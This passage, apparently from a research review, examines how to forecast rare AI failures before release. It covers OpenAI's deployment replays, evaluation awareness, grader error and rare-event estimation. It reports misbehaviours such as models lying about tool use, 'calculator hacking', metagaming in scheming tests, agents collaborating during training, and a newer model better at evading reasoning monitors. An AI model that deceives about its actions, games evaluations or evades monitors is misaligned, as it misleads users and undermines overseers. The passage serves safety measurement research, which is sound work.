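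In their main test, the researchers compared the simulation with that same assumption of no change, scoring each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test gave no evidence that it forecasts better. The result was much the same for the forecasts filed before release (p = 0.64).

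Some individual forecasts show why the average came out so even.

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(The extremism rate for GPT-5.2 is slightly higher here than above because the researchers adjusted these baseline rates to avoid zeros.)

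The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation put the rate at about a twentieth of its true value, and assuming the rate hadn't changed would have been much closer.

The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most for release decisions. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to do poorly when judged only on large changes.

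Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A developer who relied on them would have underestimated how often emotional dependence, extremism, fabrication, calculator hacking and false claims of real-world experience occurred.

The simulation predicted rates more accurately than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. But the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts, filed before release, the p-value was 0.13.

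### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't work like the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have produced the same failure rates as real use, so the difference between the two measures the error from the replay environment. They then compared this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations. GPT-5.4 wrote the replies in both, so the difference between them measures the error from the change in conversations.

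The unrealistic replay environment caused most of the largest errors. Had it been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their replays ran through different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this, but the paper has no later ChatGPT forecast to show how much the fix helped.

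Changes in the conversations were less of a problem, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only about three months apart and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

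The sample also excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build products on the models), the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore cover ordinary chat. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents with tools, which are more common in the excluded traffic.

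Each replay also stops after one reply. The new model continues a conversation that the old model helped to write, so the method can't show where the conversation would have gone if the new model had written every reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That is some reassurance about average rates, but it is weak evidence about rare harms that build up over a long exchange.

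### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Replays should reduce it because the prompts come from real users.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each transcript as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how its overseers would judge it.

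| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of capability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The model apparently identified tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The 26.8% figure comes almost entirely from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied more than half of the scheming transcripts. The rate was below 3% in most of the other scheming tests.

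These results strongly suggest that replays look like real use to GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, whereas before a real release the new model would continue conversations written partly by its predecessor. A more capable model might detect the difference.

Awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use, which may be a flaw. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the gap to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file someone has edited since the model last read it. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. If replays contain fewer of these surprises, they may leave out some of the riskiest moments.

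*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Many people expect the opposite, that models behave better when they recognise a test, which would make ratings too favourable.

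This may be because the models misjudged what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed them substantially, in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a warning for part of a puzzle might think it is supposed to get around the warning.

So evaluation awareness can make a system look either more or less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores in the evaluation still tended to behave better in real use. Such a test can help rank models even when the failure rate it estimates is wrong. These results are averages, so they don't show whether the rarest and worst failures are more likely in a test or in real use.

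### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, in place of OpenAI's private ones, which they don't have. Volunteers shared these chats between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models.

Forecasts from WildChat replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they are useful but weak evidence for choosing between two models.

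*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real-use rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real-use rates. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no model did this at the time volunteers wrote those conversations. Old conversations can evidently reveal a new model's behaviors, at least when those behaviors are common.

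Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the other categories. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so the larger figure probably uses a different measure. Either way, short chats from 2023 are a poor guide to how agents behave when they work with tools for hours.

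Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Another experiment by Sheahan and Carroll bears on whether tests for severe failures measure what they are meant to. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking high-stakes misbehaviour. Ranking those 11 by how often their replies were flagged gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score (a rank correlation of 0.97). Models that behave well in everyday chat may also behave well when the stakes are high. But Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect ordinary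 faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, in which case a good score would be little evidence about rare, severe failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

All of these checks come from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the results but adds no outside test, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The main results would be hard to replicate because the conversations and the true rates are private. Another developer could repeat the study on its own traffic, as Williams and colleagues encourage.

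### Replaying an agent's work

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 picked the wrong session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of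 it. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use. This is promising, but GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the tool simulator, and a stronger model might notice flaws that it missed. The researchers also used the method to predict that GPT-5.5 would behave worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories when used inside the company. The paper doesn't report whether this prediction was correct.

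### How rare a failure can a replay find?

The automated audit has had one success. It detected calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, when the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release. They conclude that they would have caught the behaviour before launch. But calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases they studied, so detecting it is weak evidence that the audit can find rare ones.

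For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that happened at least ten times in a sample of 700,000. A behaviour that occurs 20 times on average in a sample of that size (0.00286%) has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which brings the total chance of missing any of them to at most 5%.

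The audit found nothing new, as predicted. But even if it works as well as the researchers assumed, a new behaviour could still occur 30,000 times in a billion replies without being caught. The 700,000 conversations also come from after the release, while the forecast was based on a sample of about 200,000 from GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, a behaviour could occur in about 0.01% of replies, or 100,000 times in a billion, without being caught before release.

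Known behaviours are easier to measure, because a grader can recognise a single case. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring them at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. Forecasts near that limit are also rough. If the simulation replayed all 200,000 conversations, its forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism was based on two or three flagged replies.

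Williams and colleagues accept that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. So OpenAI still uses adversarial tests and *red-teaming* (having people or other models try to make the system fail) to look for such risks.

Like AILuminate's grades, the 20 categories don't separate severe failures from mild ones, so a developer could have an accurate forecast for "violent wrongdoing" and still not know how often the worst cases occur. Graders also depend on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of that reasoning, according to the system-card passages that thezvi quotes.

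More conversations would lower the detection limit, but old chats still wouldn't cover new uses, such as the very long tasks that OpenAI gave its long-horizon model.

For rare failures in existing kinds of use, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. They cite the work on extreme-value forecasts and importance sampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is risky, and all severe failures occur in those. Replaying only the risky ones would raise the failure rate in the replayed sample from one in 10 million to one in 10,000. The developer would first need a way to pick out the risky conversations, and would still miss any severe failure in a conversation that looked safe.

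## What must a second classifier achieve inside the low-risk group?

A developer could use a *second-stage classifier* to find severe failures in conversations with low first-stage risk scores. It examines only those conversations.

In an invented example, a company uses a first score to rate 1,000,000 interactions, of which 1,000 are severe failures. The score flags 50,000 interactions, including 600 of the failures.

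| | Severe failure | No severe failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first score | 600 | 49,400 | 50,000 |
| Passed (the low-risk group) | 400 | 949,600 | 950,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first score is useful, since an interaction it flags is about 28 times as likely to be a severe failure as one it passes. But 400 severe failures remain in the low-risk group, or one in every 2,375 interactions. A second classifier with 50% sensitivity would find 200 of them, and the number of false alarms would depend on its specificity.

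| Specificity | Severe failures found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 9,496 | 2% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 950 | 17% | 500 |
| 99.98% | 200 | 190 | 51% | 2,500 |

The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (1 − specificity). It measures how much more often the classifier flags a severe failure than a harmless interaction. It also gives the quickest way to work out what a flag is worth:

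odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the low-risk group, the odds of a severe failure before any flag are 400 to 949,600, or 1 to 2,374. For a flag to have an even chance of being right, the classifier's likelihood ratio must be about 2,400. Raising sensitivity from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, states the general rule. If the base rate is π and a share α of flags should be correct, then

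likelihood ratio ≥ (α / (1 − α)) × ((1 − π) / π)

Pollanen studies the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a flag needs a ratio of 32 to be right half the time. Published studies suggest that current tools reach about 2 to 6, which would make between 6% and 16% of their flags correct. The first score in the invented example has a ratio of 12. The second classifier needs a ratio of 50, about four times as high, to reach even the top row of the table, and it has to do so using only the cases that the first score rated low-risk, correctly or not.

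A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, because AUROC measures only ranking. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), for example, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but only 0.4% of its flags would be correct if one case in 1,000 were an attack.

### What the first score leaves behind

A company could catch more severe failures by lowering the first score's threshold, which would cost less than adding a second classifier. How many more it would catch depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of severe and harmless interactions each follow a bell curve, with the same spread. Lowering the threshold enough to add 9,496 false alarms would then catch about 33 more severe failures. The second classifier in the top row catches 200 with the same number of false alarms, so it must use information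 that the first score doesn't capture.

A second classifier with the same inputs can improve on the first score's ranking only if that score is inaccurate. Suppose the first score uses only whether a request concerns medication and whether it mentions a child, and gives each of the four combinations its true failure rate. A second classifier that sees only those two facts cannot distinguish between requests with the same combination, even if one ends in disaster, so it can at best repeat the first score's ranking.

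A score can be calibrated without using all the information in its inputs, as when it gives every request the overall failure rate. To use all the information, a score must match the true failure rate for every combination of inputs, which statisticians call being well specified. Pollanen proves that any recalibration that keeps cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at every threshold unchanged, so it can't supply the missing information.

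A second classifier can improve on the first score in two ways. It can correct the first score's errors. For instance, the first score might add a few points for medication and a few for a child, when the danger comes mainly from the combination. The second classifier can also use new information. For example, a classifier that reads a whole session can improve on a filter that reads one message at a time, while a larger model trained on the same messages may add much less.

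Ranking interactions is also harder within a narrow band of risk. On the bell-curve assumption, the first score has an AUROC of 0.91 across all 1,000,000 interactions but only about 0.84 within the low-risk group, because the most obvious severe failures are no longer there and the remaining ones look more like harmless interactions. To reach 50% sensitivity at 99% specificity, a second classifier whose scores followed similar curves would need an AUROC of about 0.95 within this group. If a developer tested it on all 1,000,000 interactions instead, it could get a high AUROC mostly by detecting failures the first score had already caught.

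### Too few severe failures to learn from

Training a classifier requires labelled cases, and reviewers who read interactions from the low-risk group at random would have to read about 24,000 to find 10 severe failures. If the classifier flagged five of those ten, its measured sensitivity would be 50%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%. In the whole group, that could mean finding anywhere from about 76 to 324 of the 400 severe failures.

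With 100 severe failures, the interval would narrow to between 40% and 60%, but reviewers would have to read about 240,000 interactions. Medical statisticians often ask for at least 100 events and 100 non-events to check a model's AUROC, and 200 of each to check its calibration across the range of predictions. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) consider these rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are spread.

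A simulation of a covid-19 model that was perfectly calibrated by construction illustrates the danger of small tests. Each of 100 simulated studies tested the model on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated rate of deterioration ranged from zero to about 30% across the studies. A small study could therefore wrongly suggest that a low-risk rating is sound or that it is dangerous.

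Building a model requires events too. A common rule is to have at least 10 events for each *parameter*, a number estimated from the data. A simple model with 20 parameters would need 200 severe failures, half of all those in the low-risk group. Riley, Ensor and colleagues argue in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that the right number depends on the outcome and on how much the inputs can explain. In one of their examples, 30% of patients have the outcome, and they expect a model with 20 parameters to score 0.1 on a standard measure of explained variation. The model then needs 1,698 patients, or about 25 events per parameter. By the same formula, halving the expected score to 0.05 roughly doubles the number of patients, to about 3,500. When only 1% of patients have the outcome, even a perfect model can't score above 0.11.

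These rules are for regression models. A language model adapted to the task may need fewer examples to learn from because of its earlier training. Testing it still takes as many examples, since the uncertainty in a measured sensitivity depends on the number of severe failures in the test, not on how the classifier was built.

### Saving labels

Labelling costs much less if the severe failures are already on record. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, examined 303,814 records of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. Most of the peaceful pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, carry almost no information about what leads to war. King and Zeng recommend keeping every event and a random sample of the non-events, and suggest that collecting more than two to five times as many non-events as events seldom helps much. They estimate that this approach can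 save researchers up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

In the invented example, the company might keep all 400 severe failures and 2,000 harmless interactions. One interaction in six would then be severe, and a model trained on this sample would greatly overstate the risk. To correct it, King and Zeng subtract the following from the model's constant:

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

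Here τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ is the share in the sample. The result is about 6.2, which divides the odds by 475, because the company kept one in 475 harmless interactions. An interaction with an estimated risk of 50% under the uncorrected model has an actual risk of about 0.2%.

The method works for wars because historians have a list of them, but no such list exists for severe failures in the low-risk group. A company would probably have to collect the failures that users reported. King and Zeng warn about this kind of selection, using the example of a study that compares liver-cancer patients from a hospital with the general public. The hospital patients also differ in how readily they seek care. Similarly, a classifier trained on reported failures and random harmless interactions could learn to predict which users report failures.

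Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when the data contain few of them. In the simplest case that King and Zeng work out, the error in the log-odds is about one divided by twice the number of events. With 10 severe failures, the estimated odds would be about 5% too low, and with 400 the error would almost disappear. The 5% error is small compared with the uncertainty from having only 10 cases, though they also report simulations in which the bias was as large as some published effects.

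If all 10 severe failures share a feature that no harmless interaction has, ordinary logistic regression has no finite best estimate for that feature's weight. Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* recommends penalized likelihood, which keeps the estimate finite and takes almost no extra computing time. However, penalized likelihood can't determine whether the failures share that feature by coincidence.

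### Why rebalancing rarely helps

A classifier that labeled every interaction in the low-risk group harmless would be 99.96% accurate. Developers often try to keep a classifier from learning to do this by *rebalancing* the training data until events and non-events are equally common. They may discard non-events, duplicate events, or use SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic events by interpolating between real ones.

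van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods with logistic regression. They used data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing, but the rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of about four.

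At a threshold of 50%, the ordinary model caught only 31% of the cancers, while the rebalanced models caught around 70%, with more false alarms. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 19% had much the same effect and left its probabilities unchanged.

In simulations where 1% of patients had the event, models trained on rebalanced data overstated the odds by a factor of 90 or more. In the low-risk group, training on equal classes would inflate the odds by a factor of 2,374, so the average interaction would appear to have a 50% risk. A company that meant to review only interactions with a risk above 1% would end up reviewing some with a true risk as low as one in 235,000.

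The company can correct this distortion with a method like King and Zeng's, so discarding harmless cases makes sense when it saves the cost of labelling them. Discarding cases that are already labelled doesn't improve the model.

The evidence from other kinds of model is more mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites one study in which a more elaborate form of oversampling improved the detection of rare deaths. It cites another in which resampling raised some models' apparent discrimination but often made them predict too many events. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, a logistic model had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.180 when trained with SMOTE and 0.122 without it.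 van den Goorbergh and colleagues didn't test event rates below 1%, so their results may not hold unchanged at one in 2,375.

### The "double whammy"

When an event is rare, it is hard to gather enough data, and predictions are disappointing even after the data are collected. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) describes both problems in suicide research. In most populations, a person's risk of dying by suicide is low, usually below 1%.

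Detecting the effect of even a single risk factor can take a lot of data. Suppose the factor doubles the risk, half of people have it, and 1% of those without it have the event. A study then needs more than 5,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If only 10% of people have the factor, it needs more than 14,000. The required number grows roughly in proportion to the rarity of the event, so at a rate of one in 2,375, a study would need over 100,000 people even if half of them had the factor.

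Many studies test far more factors than their number of events can support. Fanshawe and Fazel cite one that examined 2,978 risk factors with 222 suicide events, and another that used 272 factors with 33 events. Models built on so many factors and so few events can easily fit coincidences.

Even with larger datasets, a second classifier would still need strong predictors. At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to indicate a 10% risk, 33 to indicate 25% and 99 to indicate 50%. Fanshawe and Fazel doubt that predictors of suicide can reach such values, since one review suggested that the best machine-learning methods might perform like a single factor with an odds ratio of 12. At the low-risk group's base rate, a flag would need likelihood ratios of about 264, 791 and 2,374 to indicate the same three levels of risk.

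Researchers can get more events by predicting a more common outcome, such as self-harm instead of suicide. Fanshawe and Fazel caution that the two are imperfectly linked, and that doctors may not act on a prediction of self-harm. An AI developer who trained a classifier on mild failures would similarly rely on a link between mild and severe failures, for which there is little evidence.

### When the grader is wrong

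The same calculation applies to graders. Suppose a model produces one severe failure per 100,000 outputs, and its grader catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the grader flags one real failure and about 100 harmless outputs, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate about 100 times too high.

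*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts. When 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. The team therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, treats sudden rises in measured prevalence as suspect, and sends the most influential detections to human experts.

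If f is the grader's false-positive rate and r its sensitivity, a standard correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

If the measured rate is 101 per 100,000, the grader's false-positive rate f is 0.1% and its detection rate r is 100%, the corrected rate is one per 100,000. If f were 0.099% instead, the corrected rate would be two per 100,000. To know f to within about 1% of its value, the developer would have to test the grader on about 10 million outputs known to be harmless, enough to produce about 10,000 false positives. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable when r and f are close, because it divides by their difference.

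Missed failures can distort a measured failure rate, as false alarms can. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates rates below 75% and understates those above. A grader that has poor sensitivity and rarely raises false alarms can understate low rates too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with transaction agents. It flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction can recover a failure rate from a count of zero.

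The rule of three gives a weaker limit when the grader misses failures. If a grader catches a fifth of severe failures, 10,000 tests without a flag rule out only rates above about 0.15%, instead of 0.03%. Even calculating that limit requires measuring the grader's sensitivity against human labels, and rare failures provide few cases to measure it on.

A second grader could recheck the outputs that the first one flagged. If it also had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and its errors were independent of the first grader's, about 91% of the outputs that both flagged would be real failures. But two language models may well misjudge the same borderline outputs, just as separately written programs failed on the same hard inputs.

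### When a mostly wrong flag is worth having

A second classifier can save reviewers a great deal of work even if only 2% of its flags are correct. Reviewers who read the low-risk group at random would read 2,375 interactions for each severe failure they found. If they read only what the second classifier flagged at 99% specificity, they would read about 48.

Whether 48 reviews are worth it depends on the cost of a review and the harm that a discovery prevents. van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe a measure called *net benefit*, which makes the trade-off explicit. The user chooses a threshold t, the lowest risk at which it is worth acting. A threshold of 1% means accepting up to 99 false alarms for each true one. Before dividing by the number of cases, the net benefit is

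true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 1%, the second classifier scores 200 − 9,496/99, or about 104, so using it is better than leaving the group alone. At 5%, it scores about −300, so the company would do better to ignore it. The classifier breaks even when the threshold equals its positive predictive value, here about 2%.

The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the classifier. If a review takes a reader only half a minute, a threshold well below 1% may be justified. Closing a user's account probably isn't justified, since the company would wrongly close about 47 accounts for each severe failure it stopped. Fanshawe and Fazel think it can be useful to learn that a patient's risk is 5% to 10% instead of 1%, because it may prompt a conversation about safety planning, which takes little effort. In the courts that Pollanen studied, a flag can lead to jail.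 If 10% of flags are correct, a court that detains everyone flagged locks up ten people to prevent one violent offence.

Even if each review costs little, the total cost can be high. At a billion interactions a day, the second classifier would flag about 9.7 million. If each reviewer could read 1,000 a day, the company would need about 9,700 reviewers. At 99.9% specificity, it would need about 1,150. They would still have to reach each flagged interaction before the harm was done.

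## Have learned classifiers found rare failures in AI systems?

Learned classifiers have found rare failures in simulators. A classifier trained on weaker versions of an agent found the finished agent's failures hundreds or thousands of times faster than random testing did. There is less evidence about classifiers that monitor real conversations, and apparently none about classifiers that identify dangerous systems.

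### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over. Each run began with a random track shape for the car or a random standing pose for the body.

A classifier needs examples of failure, but the fully trained agents rarely failed. A typical humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 runs and then fell about once in 110,000. The researchers therefore used records from the agents' training, when earlier versions had failed more often. The classifier estimated the probability that an agent would fail from the starting situation and the stage of training.

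To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of runs they needed, across five agents of each kind.

| How the researchers chose situations | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Repeating situations that caused failures in training | No failures found | 10,000 |
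| Highest risk according to the classifier | 5 | 33 |

An evaluator who tested the humanoid agent at random would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, by the rule of three. That is more runs than the agent's training took. The classifier cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, though training the classifier took another 70 minutes.

Rerunning situations in which an agent had already failed worked much less well than using the classifier, and it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. An agent can learn to handle those particular situations and still fail in similar ones. The classifier did better because it had learned what makes a situation difficult.

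### From failures to a failure rate

An evaluator who tests only the riskiest situations will see far more failures than users would. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, applied to situations instead of answers. They draw situations at random and test each one with probability √f, where f is the classifier's predicted risk. The estimated failure rate is then

(average of √f over random situations) × (sum of 1/√f over the failures) / (number of tests)

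They show that the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right and the same situation can end either way.

In an invented example, a classifier sorts 10,000 random situations into two groups.

| Predicted risk | Situations | Chance of a test | Tests | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 9,900 | 1% | 99 | 100 |

Suppose the agent really fails in 10% of the risky situations and never in the others. The evaluator sees about five failures in 149 tests. Each counts twice, so the estimate is 10 failures in 10,000 situations, or 0.1%. This matches the true rate, even though the classifier's 25% was much too high. Errors in the classifier make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every situation has some chance of being tested.

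In the driving experiment, 750 runs were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 runs for random testing. The humanoid experiment needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so an evaluator would have had no basis for choosing among them. Using the classifier, the researchers picked a version that was more than three times less likely to fall. The safest version was not always the latest one, so a developer who tests an early version thoroughly can't assume that later ones are at least as safe.

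### When the finished agent fails differently

The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in much the same situations as the finished one. In the invented example, suppose the agent also fails in one in 1,000 of the situations that the classifier considers safe. This doubles the true failure rate to about 0.2%. But the evaluator runs only 99 tests in those situations, and about nine times out of ten the agent will pass them all, giving an estimate of about 0.1%. If it fails one, that failure counts as 100 and the estimate rises to about 1.1%. These estimates average out to the correct rate, but a developer who runs the evaluation once will probably get one that is too low.

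Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe some protections against it. A classifier trained on weak agents usually overestimates risk, and their humanoid classifier gave higher risk estimates to situations unlike any in its training data. An evaluator can also run random tests alongside the chosen ones, which at worst doubles the number of tests, but random tests would seldom find a rare new failure.

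In both experiments, the estimates approached the true failure rates, which the researchers knew from running 5 million random driving tests and 20 million random humanoid tests. A developer who could run that many random tests on a real system would have little need for the classifier.

Training records also help only if someone has labelled the failures in them. OpenAI discovered only after the Hugging Face intrusion that its agents had sometimes collaborated during training, so a classifier trained on its earlier labels would presumably not have learned to detect collaboration.

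### The same idea in language models

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* comes closest to this approach for language models. The researchers varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and learned which values caused errors. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 82% of the errors on one problem occurred when one fraction in it was 2/7. Concentrating tests on such values reduced the number of runs needed for an equally precise estimate by a factor of up to 156.

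Their method learns only from failures of the model under test, so a round of testing without failures gives it nothing to learn from. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few errors. Weaker versions of a model could supply the missing examples. Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of a model for a similar purpose by steering its activations.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that steering also depends on examples of the failure, which may be hard to get. They instead retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely, guided by a score that can improve before the event has occurred. They tested this in two small models on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average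 more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the retraining.

The estimates were still rough. For a typical event, 95% of the estimates made with 128 samples from the retrained copy of the smaller model fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Yang and colleagues also warn that the copy may concentrate on a few easy-to-find ways to fail and neglect others, which is the same problem as in the invented example.

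In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the original model write many answers at once. They use its activations, without a second model, to pick out the unfinished answers most likely to end in the rare event, and devote more of the remaining samples to those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks.

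Like the forecasting methods, all of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance, so they would not on their own discover a failure that nobody had tested for.

### Cheap filters for live conversations

A company with a billion conversations a day may not be able to afford to check them all with a large model. It can instead use a *cascade*, in which a cheap filter scores every conversation and passes only some to a stronger model.

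McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a cascade from *activation probes*. A probe is a very small classifier that uses the activations a language model has already produced while handling a conversation, so running it takes almost no extra compute. The researchers trained their probes to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which the model's output could lead to significant harm, using conversations written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests designed to provoke harmful answers.

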